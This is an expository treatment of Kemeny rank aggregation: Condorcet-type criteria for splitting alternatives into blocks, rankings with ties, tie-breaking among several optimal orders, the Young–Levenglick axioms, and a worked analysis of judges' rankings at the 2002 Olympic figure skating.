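Because the extended Condorcet criterion keeps tied alternatives in one block, it can leave open comparisons on which all voters agree. Suppose one voter ranks five alternatives abcde and another ranks them adbce. Alternative a beats all the others, e loses to all the others, and b beats c by 2–0, but d ties with both b and c. The finest partition is therefore {a}, {b, c, d}, {e}. It permits six rankings, and three of them put c above b although both voters prefer b.

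Kawashima and Sukegawa use this pattern of majorities to illustrate the strong Condorcet criterion, which Ando, Sukegawa and Takagi (2022) introduced in *Strong Condorcet Criterion for the Linear Ordering Problem*. We draw an arrow from x to y if x beats y, and no arrow between tied alternatives. The criterion requires x to be above y whenever x beats y and no chain of arrows leads from y back to x. In the example, no arrow connects d with b or c, so no chain leads from c back to b, and b must be above c. Only abcde, abdce and adbce remain. All three are Kemeny orders because they follow the two voters wherever the voters agree.

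Every Kemeny order meets the strong criterion. To prove this, we take a Kemeny order r and put two alternatives in the same group if a chain of strict wins leads from each to the other. Wins between groups cannot form a cycle, so we can order the groups so that no alternative loses to one in a later group. If we keep r's order within each group, the new ranking overrules the same majorities as r inside the groups and none between them. If r overruled a majority between two groups, the new ranking would have a smaller total distance than r, which is impossible because r is a Kemeny order. A Kemeny order can therefore overrule a majority only if that majority is part of a cycle of strict wins.

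With strict ballots and an odd number of voters, no pairwise vote can tie, and the strong criterion settles the order of no more pairs than Truchon's does. With an even number of voters, it can settle many more, which Ando and colleagues point out saves time when listing all the Kemeny orders.

Someone who needs only one Kemeny order can also use the ties to split a block. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) restates a known result for any division of the alternatives into two sets. If at least half the voters prefer each member of the first set to each member of the second, some Kemeny order places the whole first set above the second. In the example, dividing the alternatives into {a, b, c} and {d, e} leads to abcde, and dividing them into {a, d} and {b, c, e} leads to adbce. Neither division leads to abdce, so this shortcut can miss Kemeny orders.

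### Rankings that contain ties

Judges may be unable to separate two skaters, and a committee may be content to rank two projects equally. Allowing ties greatly increases the number of possible rankings. Three alternatives have 6 strict rankings, but 13 rankings if ties are allowed. Five alternatives have 120 strict rankings, but 541 if ties are allowed.

The Kemeny–Snell distance compares two such rankings pair by pair. A pair adds 0 if both rankings treat it the same way, 1 if one ranking ties it and the other does not, and 2 if they order it oppositely. For strict rankings this is twice the Kendall tau distance. Suppose that u voters rank x above y, v rank y above x, and t place them level. The pair's contribution to the total distance then depends on the collective ranking as follows:

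| Collective ranking | Contribution of the pair |
|---|---|
| x above y | 2v + t |
| x and y level | u + v |
| y above x | 2u + t |

If the ballots are strict, allowing ties in the result never lowers the minimum total distance. Any group of tied alternatives can be put in some strict order or in its reverse. If u voters agree with the first order on a pair and v disagree, the pair adds 2v to the total under that order and 2u under the reverse. The average is u + v, which is what the pair adds when tied. Summed over all pairs in the group, at least one of the two orders is therefore at least as good as the tie.

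Ties on the ballots change this by raising the average distance of the two strict orders to u + v + t. Each voter who ties x and y adds 1 to that average but nothing to the distance of a tied result. Placing x above y gives a smaller distance than tying them only if u > v + t, meaning that more than half of all voters, including those who tie the two, rank x above y. *A new binary programming formulation and social choice property for Kemeny rank aggregation* (Yoo and Escobedo, 2020) bases a criterion for rankings with ties on this comparison. Yoo's dissertation calls such a majority "decisive".

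A nine-judge example in Yoo's (2021) dissertation, *Theoretical and Practical Advances in Computational Social Choice and Crowdsourcing*, shows why Truchon's criterion no longer works. Three judges submit (ac)b, where brackets mark tied alternatives, three submit b(ac), and the other three submit (ab)c, abc and a(bc), respectively.

| Pair | Votes | Judges who tie it | Cost of the majority's order | Cost of a tie |
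|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 5–3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| b over c | 5–3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| a over c | 3–0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The majorities have no cycle and form the ranking abc, which has a total distance of 20. Placing all three level reduces the total to 19, and every other ranking has a total of at least 21. Each pair's distance is smallest with a above b, b above c, and a level with c, but no ranking can meet all three conditions. Because six judges tie a and c, keeping that tie and giving up the other two comparisons gives the smallest total.

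Yoo and Escobedo therefore require larger majorities. Their non-strict extended Condorcet criterion applies to an ordered division into blocks if, for every pair from different blocks, more than half of all voters rank the member of the earlier block above the other. Every optimal ranking then places the earlier block strictly above the later one. If a ranking doesn't, we can put the blocks in order without changing the relations inside each block. Every pair from different blocks then adds as little as possible to the total distance from the voters' rankings, so the total falls. In the nine-judge example, only three judges rank a above c, so all three alternatives stay in one block.

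This condition is demanding, but it still splits many real profiles into blocks. Yoo tested it on 378 PrefLib profiles of complete rankings with ties, and 230 had at least two blocks. On 177 of these, each with at most 300 alternatives, solving the blocks separately cut the average computing time by 25 percent when there were two blocks and by 96 percent when there were 21 to 30.

The lower bounds for strict rankings also need adjusting. In the nine-judge example, adding up the lowest penalty for each pair gives a bound of 7 + 7 + 3 = 17. Akbari and Escobedo, in *Lower Bounds on Kemeny Rank Aggregation with Non-Strict Rankings*, raise such a bound by finding three alternatives whose lowest-penalty relations contradict one another and checking all 13 possible rankings of them. In this example, their method raises the bound to 19, which proves that the complete tie is optimal.

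### What a tie should cost

Whether this complete tie is a sensible result depends on the penalty for ties. Akbari and Escobedo (2023), in *Beyond Kemeny rank aggregation*, study a distance in which a reversed pair adds 1 and a pair tied in only one of the rankings adds p. With p = 1/2, this is half the Kemeny–Snell distance, so the optimal rankings are the same. A smaller p would break the triangle inequality, because the distances from xy to a tie and from the tie to yx would sum to 2p, which is less than the direct distance of 1.

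For the nine judges, abc has a total disagreement of 6 + 8p with the ballots, and the complete tie has 19p. At p = 0.5 these are 10 and 9.5, so the tie wins. At p = 0.6 they are 10.8 and 11.4, and abc is the only optimal ranking. When p exceeds 2/3, (ac)b and b(ac) become optimal, with a total of 8 + 5p each. Whether a and c should be tied therefore depends on p as well as the ballots, and a small change in p can reverse the answer.

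Akbari and Escobedo extend the criterion to every p above 0. The condition for placing x in an earlier block than y becomes

u > v and u > ((1 − p)/p) × v + t.

These inequalities mean that putting x above y adds a smaller penalty than either of the other two relations. At p = 1/2 they reduce to u > v + t.

### When alternatives must be level

Yoo and Escobedo's criterion can force one alternative above another but cannot force a tie. In 2026, Kawashima and Sukegawa proved two theorems that strengthen the criterion and add a condition for ties. They score each of the three possible relations between two alternatives and look for the ranking with the highest total. For ballots under the Kemeny–Snell distance, the scores are u − v for x above y, v − u for y above x, and t for a tie. A relation's score and its cost add up to the number of voters, so the ranking with the highest total score has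 the smallest total distance.

They then draw an arrow from x to y if "x above y" has a higher score than either of the other two relations. They draw arrows in both directions if a tie has the highest score or if exactly two relations share the highest score. If all three scores are equal, the pair gets no arrow, since its order cannot affect the total.

By the first theorem, the strong criterion for rankings with ties, every optimal ranking places x strictly above y if an arrow leads from x to y and no chain of arrows leads back. This improves on Yoo and Escobedo's criterion by ignoring pairs with three equal scores. On real ballots, the three scores are equal only if nobody ties the pair and the voters split evenly. This cannot happen with an odd number of voters, so the two criteria then determine the order of the same pairs.

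The second theorem concerns groups of alternatives in which a chain of arrows leads from each alternative to every other. If a tie scores at least as high as either strict order for every pair in such a group, some optimal ranking ties the whole group. Any pair in that group for which a tie scores strictly higher than both strict orders is tied in every optimal ranking. This holds because the whole group can always share one place, which gives every pair its highest score at once.

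Kawashima and Sukegawa illustrate both theorems with four alternatives and these scores:

| Pair | First above second | Second above first | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| a and c, a and d, b and c, b and d | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c and d | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The groups are {a, b} and {c, d}. By the first theorem, a and b are both above c and d. By the second, a and b must be level, while c and d may be. The optimal rankings are (ab)(cd) and (ab)cd, each with a total of 3 + 4 × 3 + 2 = 17. No ranking can have a higher total, since every pair already has its highest score.

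Ballots cannot produce these scores, because with ballots a tie always scores at least the average of the two strict orders. But two voters who submit (ab)(cd) and (ab)cd produce the same groups and the same two optimal rankings. The second theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The nine judges do not meet it, because a has a decisive majority over b, yet their only optimal ranking is a complete tie.

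### Several Kemeny orders

Even if all ballots and results must be strict, the Kemeny rule can return more than one ranking. The voters abc, bca and cab produce a cycle in which each majority has a margin of 1, so every ranking overrules at least one of them. The ranking abc overrules only c's win over a, bca only a's win over b, and cab only b's win over c. These three rankings tie with a total distance of 4 each, while the other three each overrule two majorities and have a total distance of 5.

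If two voters submit opposite rankings, every possible ranking is a Kemeny order, because the voters disagree on every pair. With five alternatives, two such ballots produce 120 Kemeny orders. Yoo cites work by the measurement scientist Sergey Muravyov, who found that Kemeny orders can outnumber the ballots and differ greatly from one another. In *How to transform all multiple solutions of the Kemeny Ranking Problem*, Muravyov, Baranov and Emelyanova (2019) later looked for a way to reduce the Kemeny orders to one ranking.

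Truchon proposed ranking the alternatives by their average place across all the Kemeny orders. Truchon calls the result the mean Kemeny ranking only if it agrees with at least one Kemeny order, except that it may tie alternatives which that order separates.

In the women's short program at the 2002 Olympics, the block of skaters F to K has four Kemeny orders: FIGHJK, FGHKIJ, FGHJKI and FGHIJK. The average places are 1 for F, 2.25 for G, 3.25 for H, 4.25 for I, 5 for J and 5.25 for K. Sorting the skaters by average place gives FGHIJK, which is one of the four orders, so the mean Kemeny ranking exists. It is a reasonable compromise, since I's place varies from second to sixth while F, G and H keep their relative order in all four.

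The method fails for the block of T, U and V in the same program. T beats V, V beats U, and U beats T, and the Kemeny orders are UTV and TVU. The average places are 1.5 for T, 2 for U and 2.5 for V, which gives TUV. UTV overrules only V's win over U, and TVU overrules only U's win over T, but TUV overrules both wins. The margins of these two wins must be equal because both Kemeny orders are optimal, so the average ranking overrules twice as much as either.

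A larger example from Truchon has six Kemeny orders: EADFBC, EADBCF, EABCDF, DFEABC, DEAFBC and DEABCF. Averaging the positions in these orders gives EDABFC, which is not one of the six and ranks D second, although none of them does.

Averaging can also produce ties. If judge 3 swaps C and F in Truchon's earlier example with seven judges and the single Kemeny order EABCDF, there are three Kemeny orders, which end in CDF, DFC and FCD. C, D and F are each fourth, fifth and sixth once, and Truchon sees good grounds for declaring them level. But the strict orders are better by the Kemeny–Snell distance. In a three-way cycle with equal margins and strict ballots, the total distance from the ballots is larger for a complete tie than for the best strict orders, by exactly that margin. For the ballots abc, bca and cab, the total is 9 for the tie and 8 for the best strict orders. The argument for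 the tie is that it treats the three skaters equally, although it disagrees slightly more with the judges.

### Choosing one ranking

Some profiles make it impossible to choose a single strict ranking while treating all voters and all alternatives equally. One example is the profile in which three voters submit the ballots abc, bca and cab. If we rename a as b, b as c, and c as a, the ballots become bca, cab and abc, which are the same three ballots submitted by different voters. A rule that ignores both the voters' identities and the alternatives' names would have to return a ranking that the renaming leaves unchanged, but the renaming changes every strict ranking. A group that insists on a single strict ranking must therefore favour some voter or alternative, or leave the choice to chance.

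| Method | Treats voters equally? | Treats alternatives equally? | Always gives one strict ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return all Kemeny orders | yes | yes | no |
| Mean Kemeny ranking | yes | yes | no |
| Kemeny order closest to the Borda or Copeland ranking | yes | yes | no |
| Draw a Kemeny order at random | yes, before the draw | yes, before the draw | yes |
| Follow a fixed list of the alternatives | yes | no | yes |
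| Follow one voter's ballot | no | yes | yes |

To break ties with a fixed list, we keep the Kemeny orders that rank the list's first alternative highest, then, among these, the ones that rank its second alternative highest, and so on until one order is left. In the example, an alphabetical list selects abc from the three orders, regardless of who submitted which ballot. Using last year's ranking as the list would instead favour the incumbents. If the list is the chair's ballot, no alternative has a built-in advantage, but the chair has more influence than the other voters. In the example, the chair's ballot becomes the collective ranking.

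A random draw avoids both kinds of favouritism only if every Kemeny order has the same chance, which generally requires finding all of them or sampling them evenly. Taking the first one that a solver finds is not a fair draw, since the result can depend on the order in which the alternatives were entered. Even a fair draw can give different results from the same ballots if the group repeats it.

Truchon suggests using the Borda or Copeland ranking as a second criterion when no mean Kemeny ranking exists. For T, U and V this doesn't break the tie either, because UTV and TVU are equally far from the Borda ranking TUV, and equally far from the Copeland ranking, which ties all three skaters. Truchon reports TVU "for no particular reason". An arbitrary choice is harmless in a paper that compares voting rules, but in a competition this one would put U last among the three instead of first, so the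 organisers should choose the tie-breaking method before they see the ballots.

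## A worked case: judges' rankings in Olympic figure skating

Truchon compared the Kemeny rule with figure skating's own rules on 30 Olympic competitions, including the 2002 women's short program, in which T, U and V form a cycle. Figure skating suits this comparison because its judges in effect submitted rankings. Each judge gave every skater two marks between 0 and 6, one for technical merit and one for presentation, and the sum of the two only determined the skater's place in that judge's ranking. The official rule then combined the nine judges' rankings.

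The places below first also mattered. A skater's final score was half her place in the short program plus her place in the free skating, the longer second part, and the lowest score won. Gordon and Truchon (2007), in *Social Choice, Optimal Inference and Figure Skating*, add that a skater with a low place could lose funding and entry to later competitions. A low place could also reduce the number of skaters her country could send and affect its right to nominate judges.

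### The two official rules

The International Skating Union, the sport's governing body, used one rule from at least 1982 until 1998 and then replaced it with another. The judges' places for six skaters in the 2002 women's short program show how the two rules differ. The places come from Olympedia, an online database of Olympic results. The skaters are labelled with Truchon's letters, which follow the official result, so F finished sixth and K eleventh.

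| Skater | Places from judges 1 to 9 | Median place | Judges who gave the median or better | Sum of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (Sebestyén) | 7, 8, 7, 6, 9, 9, 6, 7, 11 | 7 | 5 | 70 |
| G (Suguri) | 4, 13, 8, 11, 4, 12, 9, 5, 5 | 8 | 5 | 71 |
| H (Robinson) | 9, 6, 12, 8, 8, 7, 13, 9, 9 | 9 | 7 | 81 |
| I (Meier) | 13, 12, 5, 7, 11, 11, 7, 10, 7 | 10 | 5 | 83 |
| J (Gusmeroli) | 5, 7, 13, 12, 7, 8, 12, 12, 8 | 8 | 5 | 84 |
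| K (Fontana) | 10, 5, 14, 13, 10, 6, 8, 8, 12 | 10 | 6 | 86 |

The old rule starts from the median place, the smallest number p such that a majority of the judges placed the skater p-th or better. F comes first of the six with a median of 7. G and J both have 8, so the rule compares how many judges gave each of them that place or better. Both have five, so the rule adds up only the places those judges gave, and G goes ahead with the lower sum, 26 to J's 35. H follows with a median of 9. K and I both have 10, but K goes ahead because six judges placed K 10th or better and five placed I 10th or better. The old rule's order is FGJHKI. If two skaters are still level after these three steps, the rule compares the sums of all their places, which amounts to the Borda rule.

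The new rule counts how many other skaters each skater beats or ties with in the pairwise votes, and uses the Borda rule to separate equal counts. F beats 20 of the other 26 skaters, G and H beat 19 each, I and J 18 each, and K 17. The Borda rule, which compares sums of places, then puts G above H and I above J, which gives FGHIJK. I's sum is 83 and J's is 84, so a difference of one place on one judge's ballot decided who finished ninth.

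This is the Copeland rule, except that a tie counts as a full win instead of half a win. Truchon constructed an example with eight judges in which this difference changes the winner, but found no Olympic competition in which it mattered.

Unlike the old rule, the new one meets the extended Condorcet criterion. In the same short program, six of the nine judges ranked R (Elina Kettunen) above S (Mojca Kopač), and neither skater is part of a cycle, but the old rule would have placed S ahead of R. Both have a median place of 19, but six judges placed S nineteenth or better and only five placed R that high. Few spectators probably knew which rule applied. Truchon notes that the CBS SportsLine website described the old one during the 2002 Games, and Olympedia's page on the event still does.

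### Cycles among expert judges

Truchon's data cover the short and free programs of the men's, women's and pairs events in 1976, 1988, 1992, 1994 and 2002. Since the judges watch the same performances and are supposed to assess them impartially, their rankings should be similar and cycles should be rare. Truchon was surprised to find cycles in 12 of the 30 competitions. Some of these cycles include tied votes, which are possible even with nine judges because a judge can rank two skaters equally.

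The paper reports 19 cycles on disjoint sets of skaters, but the correct count is 18, because its table lists skaters 4 to 8 and skaters 5 to 8 in the men's 1992 free program as separate sets. Only seven of the 19 cycles, from six competitions, consist entirely of strict majorities, and the others need at least one tied vote.

The largest set has nine skaters, from the women's 1988 short program, and its cycles include ties. The longest cycle of strict majorities is among F to K in 2002. Most cycles involve skaters in the middle of the field, though one in the men's 1976 short program includes the skater whom the old rule placed third. No cycle prevented a clear winner. The only competitions without a Condorcet winner were the women's free programs of 1992 and 1994, where two skaters tied for first.

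Nine of the 12 competitions with cycles were short programs. Truchon finds this paradoxical, because the short program is supposed to be the more objective part.

Truchon cites William Gehrlein's estimates that nine voters with evenly balanced preferences over three alternatives produce a cycle with a probability between 0.056 and 0.17. Gehrlein expects a much lower probability for real voters. These figures are for a single group of three, and 27 skaters contain 2,925 such groups. In the 2002 women's short program, only seven of these groups form a cycle, six among F to K and one among T, U and V. So Gehrlein can be right about three alternatives even though a long list of closely matched skaters often contains a cycle somewhere. A committee that ranks a long list should expect the same, although we can't estimate how often from a group as special as nine trained judges in one sport.

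### A Kemeny order of 27 skaters

There are about 1.1 × 10²⁸ ways to rank 27 skaters. The Copeland scores divide the 2002 field into 20 blocks, all containing a single skater except {F, G, H, I, J, K} and {T, U, V}, so most of the Kemeny order is determined before any search begins.

In the first block, each cell gives the number of judges who placed the row skater above the column skater:

| | F | G | H | I | J | K |
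|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F** | – | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| **G** | 4 | – | 6 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| **H** | 4 | 3 | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **I** | 2 | 5 | 4 | – | 5 | 4 |
| **J** | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | – | 5 |
| **K** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | – |

The cycle F → G → H → K → I → J → F runs through all six skaters. They can be ranked in 6! = 720 ways, which the paper misprints as 120. In a Kemeny order every skater must beat or tie the one directly below her, and Truchon found that only 31 of the 720 orders meet this condition. The four Kemeny orders, FGHIJK, FGHJKI, FGHKIJ and FIGHJK, each have a pairwise support of 80 out of 135, and the next best orders have 79.

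We can confirm the optimum without listing any orders. The smaller counts for the 15 pairs add up to 52. The cycles F → G → J → F, G → H → I → G and I → J → K → I have no majority in common, and every order must reverse at least one majority in each. The smallest margin in each cycle is 1, so every order has a total distance of at least 52 + 3 = 55. The order FGHIJK has a distance of 135 − 80 = 55. It reverses the 5–4 majorities for J over F, I over G, and K over I. The other three optimal orders also reverse J's win over F and two more 5–4 majorities.

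In the second block, T beats V by 6–3 and the other two majorities are 5–4. This block has two Kemeny orders, UTV and TVU. Combined with the four from the first block, they give eight Kemeny orders of the whole field. For the comparison with other rules, Truchon used the mean Kemeny ranking FGHIJK for the first block and TVU for the second.

The calculation is easy, but with so few judges, one judge's ordering of two neighbouring skaters can decide how far the partition divides the field. Ten of the 15 majorities among F to K are 5–4. Judge 6 placed J eighth and F ninth. If that judge had swapped the two, F would have beaten all the others in the block and formed a block of her own.

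### How much the rule changes the result

Truchon compares rankings by their Kendall tau distance, counting a pair as half a disagreement when only one of the two rankings ties it. The first column below is for the 2002 women's short program. The second averages Truchon's results over all 30 competitions.

| Rules compared | 2002 women's short program | Average of 30 competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny and new rule | 1 | 1.00 |
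| Kemeny and old rule | 7 | 2.18 |
| Kemeny and Borda | 2 | 2.45 |
| New rule and old rule | 6 | 1.65 |
| New rule and Borda | 1 | 1.55 |
| Old rule and Borda | 7 | 2.20 |

Even Kemeny and the old rule differ on only seven of the 351 pairs of skaters, or 2 percent. The number of differences also depends on which Kemeny order we use. Across the eight orders for this competition, it ranges from 3 to 9 for the old rule, 1 to 3 for the new rule and 2 to 4 for Borda. When a competition had no mean Kemeny ranking, Truchon generally chose the Kemeny order closest to the Copeland ranking, which makes Kemeny and the new rule look as similar as possible.

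In 2002, the new rule and Kemeny differed only in the order of U and V. T, U and V each beat six other skaters, so the new rule ranked them by their Borda scores, which gave TUV. That order overrules one more 5–4 majority than a Kemeny order does, so the total distance of the official ranking of all 27 skaters was one disagreement above the minimum.

Reversing one pair in a ranking can still change who wins a gold medal. Five of the nine judges ranked D (Sarah Hughes) above E (Mariya Butyrskaya), and both the new rule and Kemeny put Hughes fourth. The Borda rule would have put her fifth, because one judge placed her tenth, which raised her sum of places to 48 against Butyrskaya's 45. Hughes then won the free skating and finished with 3 points, 2 from the short program and 1 from the free skating. Irina Slutskaya, second in both parts, also had 3, and Hughes took the gold because the free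 skating broke the tie. With fifth place in the short program, Hughes would have had 3.5 points, and Slutskaya would have won the gold if nothing else had changed.

Nobody can say which of these rankings was correct, because the judges' opinions are the only record of the skaters' true order. Gordon and Truchon estimated that order with a statistical model in which each judge sees it with random errors and may favour skaters from the judge's own country. They calculated how far each rule's ranking was likely to be from the true one in 12 competitions from 1994 and 2002, giving more weight to mistakes near the top. Of the four rules, the new one had the smallest expected error, alone or tied, in nine competitions, Kemeny in seven, the old rule in two and Borda in one.

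These results give no reason to prefer Kemeny to the much simpler rule the sport already had. They are also weak evidence about accuracy, because the results and the estimate of the true order both come from the same rankings. If most judges made the same mistake, the model's estimate of the true order would include it.

### From rankings to points

The Skating Union dropped both official rules after the judging scandal in the pairs event at the 2002 Games. According to the Australian Olympic Committee's *New judging system adopted for figure skating*, the Union adopted, starting with the 2004–05 season, a system that awards points for each element of a routine.

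The International Skating Union's *Figure Skating Rules* describe the current scoring system. Every jump, spin or step sequence has a base value that depends on its difficulty, and up to nine judges each adjust it with a grade from −5 to +5. For each element, the system drops the highest and lowest grades and averages the rest. The judges also score composition, presentation and skating skills out of 10. The highest total from both programs, after deductions, wins.

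The judges no longer compare the skaters with one another, so there are no rankings to combine and no majorities to form a cycle. Given the same scores, two skaters finish in the same order whoever else takes part. But the result now depends on how each judge uses the scale, an effect the old rankings largely removed. Truchon cites a simulation by Bassett and Persky in which judges saw the skaters' true marks with random errors. The old median rule picked the true winner 54 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for adding up the raw marks. This is a reason to take rankings seriously, but it doesn't show how well the present system works, since that system drops extreme grades and scores each element separately.

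Rankings lasted longest at the lower levels of the sport. U.S. Figure Skating's *Iconic 6.0 Scoring Laid to Rest* (2026) reports that some American events used them until June 28, 2026, and that a simplified points system replaced them on July 1.

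## Two justifications: consistency between groups and maximum likelihood

The case for Kemeny's rule rests on two theoretical arguments, because the Olympic results cannot show whether the rule is the right one. Young and Levenglick proved that no other rule meets three conditions on how a group should combine rankings. Young later argued that if a true ranking exists and voters make random mistakes about it, the Kemeny orders are the rankings most likely to be true.

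### Three conditions that only Kemeny's rule meets

The theorem, circulated in 1977 and published in 1978, applies to rules that return one or more strict rankings for every profile. Neutrality requires that renaming the alternatives change only their names in the result. Reinforcement, which Young and Levenglick call consistency, applies when two separate groups use the same rule. If their results share at least one ranking, the merged group must select exactly the shared rankings.

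The third condition, which they name after Condorcet, has two parts:

- If x beats y, no selected ranking has y directly above x.
- If x and y tie, and the rule selects a ranking in which they are neighbours, it also selects the ranking with the two swapped.

Kemeny's rule meets the Condorcet condition because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the total distance only by the majority margin between them. It meets reinforcement because a ranking's total distance to the merged group is the sum of its distances to the two separate groups. If some rankings minimize both parts, those rankings and no others minimize the sum. If three voters rank abc, bca and cab, those three rankings are the Kemeny orders. When a fourth voter who ranks abc joins them, abc becomes the only Kemeny order because it is the only ranking common to both results.

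The Condorcet condition requires much more than placing a Condorcet winner first. Its first part is the neighbour property, which by itself implies Truchon's extended criterion. In *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, Lederer (2024) warns that other authors often misstate the theorem by replacing this condition with a weaker one, and cites a 2016 chapter by Zwicker as perhaps the most prominent example.

### How the conditions determine the ranking

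The rankings of b, c and d in the seven-voter profile illustrate the three conditions. Without a and e, three voters have bcd, two have cdb and two have dbc. We can split these voters into a group of three, with one ballot of each kind, and a group of four, with two ballots bcd, one cdb and one dbc.

In the group of three, b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by 2–1. Renaming b as c, c as d and d as b produces the same three ballots. By neutrality, the rule must therefore select all of bcd, cdb and dbc or none of them, and all of bdc, dcb and cbd or none of them. This step also requires that the result not depend on who cast which ballot, which Young and Levenglick derive from their conditions. The ranking bdc places d directly above c, although c beats d, so the Condorcet condition excludes it, and therefore also dcb and cbd. The rule must select at least one ranking, so it selects bcd,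 cdb and dbc.

In the group of four, b beats c 3–1, c beats d 3–1, and b and d tie. The Condorcet condition excludes bdc, dcb and cbd because each places an alternative directly below one it beats. When two tied alternatives are adjacent, the rule must select both orders or neither. It therefore cannot select cdb without cbd, or dbc without bdc, which leaves only bcd.

The only order that both groups select is bcd, so by reinforcement all seven voters together must select bcd alone. This is the Kemeny order, and we reached it without measuring any distance.

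The general proof first shows that the result depends only on the margins. If every pair ties, swapping tied neighbours can turn any ranking into any other, so the rule selects every ranking. Suppose two groups, G and H, have identical margins, and a third group has exactly opposite margins. Merging the third group with either G or H then produces only ties. Merging a group that selects every ranking with another group leaves the other group's result unchanged. All three groups merged must therefore have the same result as G alone and as H alone, so G and H have the same result.

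The rest of the proof is geometric. Each profile becomes a point whose coordinates are its margins, and the points at which the rule selects a given ranking form that ranking's region. By reinforcement, if the rule selects a ranking at two points, it also selects it at the points between them. Since the regions of two different rankings also overlap only on their boundaries, a flat surface separates them. When an edge of the solid inside the cube joins the corners of the two rankings, Young and Levenglick use the case of three alternatives to show that this surface is where the rankings have equal pairwise support. A selected ranking therefore has at least as much support as every ranking joined to it by an edge. On such a solid, a corner that does at least as well as all its neighbours does at least as well as every other corner, so the selected ranking is a Kemeny order. The last step excludes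 rules that select only some of the tied Kemeny orders.

Young and Levenglick also proved a stronger result. They kept neutrality and reinforcement but weakened the Condorcet condition to require only that an alternative tied with every other can change places with any neighbour. Only two rules besides Kemeny's meet these conditions. One reverses every Kemeny order, and the other always selects every ranking.

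### Why the argument fails for rules that select only winners

Reinforcement is a characteristic property of rules that award points for places, such as Borda's. Young had already proved that, among rules that select only winners, no others satisfy reinforcement and treat all voters and all alternatives equally. But rules that award points can reject a Condorcet winner, as Condorcet showed with 81 voters and three candidates, Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter has 31 first places, 39 second and 11 third, and Paul has 39, 31 and 11. Paul wins on any scale that gives more points for first place than for second, although Peter beats Paul 41–40 and Jack 60–21.

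Young and Levenglick give a direct proof, suggested by Bengt Hansson, that no rule for selecting winners can satisfy both reinforcement and Condorcet's principle. The proof needs only three candidates. Take two copies of the three-voter cycle: two voters with ABC, two with BCA and two with CAB. The rule has to select at least one winner for a single copy, say A. By reinforcement, A is also among the winners for the two copies together. In a separate group of three, two voters have ACB and one has CAB. A is the Condorcet winner in this group, so the rule selects only A. By reinforcement, the rule must then select A for the merged group of nine. But C beats both A and B by 5–4 in the merged group, so Condorcet's principle requires C. If the rule selects B or C for the cycle instead, rotating the names in the group of three gives the same contradiction.

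Kemeny's rule avoids this contradiction because the two groups have no Kemeny order in common. The six voters have the Kemeny orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and the three voters have ACB. Reinforcement for rankings therefore does not restrict the merged group's Kemeny order, which is CAB.

One can object that this makes reinforcement too easy to satisfy. Suppose a committee of ten has four ballots abc, three bca and three cab, and a committee of five has three ballots acb and two cab. The Kemeny order is abc for the first committee and acb for the second, so both put a first. When they merge, c beats both a and b by 8–7, and the Kemeny order is cab. Two committees that would each have appointed a now appoint c, yet this does not violate reinforcement, because their full rankings differed. Anyone who values reinforcement because agreement between groups should survive a merger will find this hard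 to accept, at least if the vote is to fill one post.

The objection does not affect the theorem, since its proof needs only the version for rankings. But it limits how far the theorem can justify Kemeny's rule. Two real committees will seldom arrive at the same order of ten alternatives, so the condition will rarely apply to them directly. The condition is strong enough for the proof because it covers every possible division of the voters, such as seven voters split into three and four.

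### Removing alternatives from the ends of the ranking

Kemeny's rule violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, defends a weaker version, local independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the order within any consecutive stretch of the collective ranking stay the same when all alternatives outside that stretch are removed from the ballots.

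Kemeny's rule satisfies this because a better order of the stretch on its own would also lower the total distance of the full ranking. So if the first or last alternative withdraws, the others keep their order. Young gives an example with 100 voters in which a beats b by 51–49 and c by 54–46, b beats c by 68–32, and all three beat d, e and f. The Kemeny order begins with abc whether or not d, e and f are on the ballot. The Borda rule ranks the three as bac on their own, but in the reverse order, cab, when d, e and f are included. A supporter of c could therefore make c win a Borda election by nominating d, e and f.

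Local independence does not cover the withdrawal of an alternative from the middle of the ranking. If c withdraws in the seven-voter profile, b and d become neighbours, and the 4–3 majority for d over b now decides their order. The ranking changes from abcde to adbe, although no voter's preferences have changed.

According to Young, Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies local independence and four standard conditions: equal treatment of voters, neutrality, reinforcement, and the Pareto condition that x be above y whenever all voters rank it there. The case of two alternatives connects this result to the earlier theorem. Opposed voters cancel out and the remaining voters are unanimous, so the four standard conditions leave only majority rule. Local independence then requires every pair of neighbours in the collective ranking to follow the majority, which is the first part of the Condorcet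 condition. The verbal definition of local independence does not clearly include the second part, the exchange of tied neighbours, but Lederer's restatement of Young's formal condition includes it explicitly.

### Later characterisations

Lederer studied a larger class of rules, in which a ranking gets s(i, j) points from a voter for placing the voter's i-th alternative above the voter's j-th, and loses the same number for the opposite order. The rule is Kemeny's if s(i, j) is the same for every i smaller than j, and Borda's if s(i, j) is j − i. The class also includes every other rule that awards points for places and never gives a higher place fewer points than a lower one.

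Lederer proved that a rule belongs to this class if and only if it meets six conditions. Three are reinforcement, equal treatment of voters, and equal treatment of alternatives. The fourth, a form of local independence, requires that any stretch of a selected ranking also be selected when only those alternatives are available. The last two are mild requirements that the rule respect a single voter's order of two alternatives and that a large enough group be able to outweigh a small one.

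Kemeny's rule is the only one in the class that also ignores unavailable alternatives completely. In the proof, one voter has a in place i and b in place j, and another has b in place i and a in place j, so their points cancel and a and b tie. If the first voter moves both alternatives to other places but keeps their order, a and b must still tie when only they are available. The new places must therefore give as many points as the old ones, so s(i, j) depends only on which of i and j is higher.

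Rules that award points for places have a different advantage. If they keep counting the original ballots, removing any alternatives, even from the middle, leaves the rest in the same order. In the seven-voter profile, c stays ahead of b by 14–13 after a and e withdraw, but only because of where voters had placed a and e. Recounting from the shortened ballots gives b 8 points, c 7 and d 6. This result no longer depends on a and e, but it puts b ahead of c. By Arrow's theorem, no rule that places x above y whenever all voters do can have both advantages unless one voter dictates the result. Choosing between Kemeny and Borda on these grounds means deciding whether it is worse for absent alternatives to influence the result or for a withdrawal to reorder the others.

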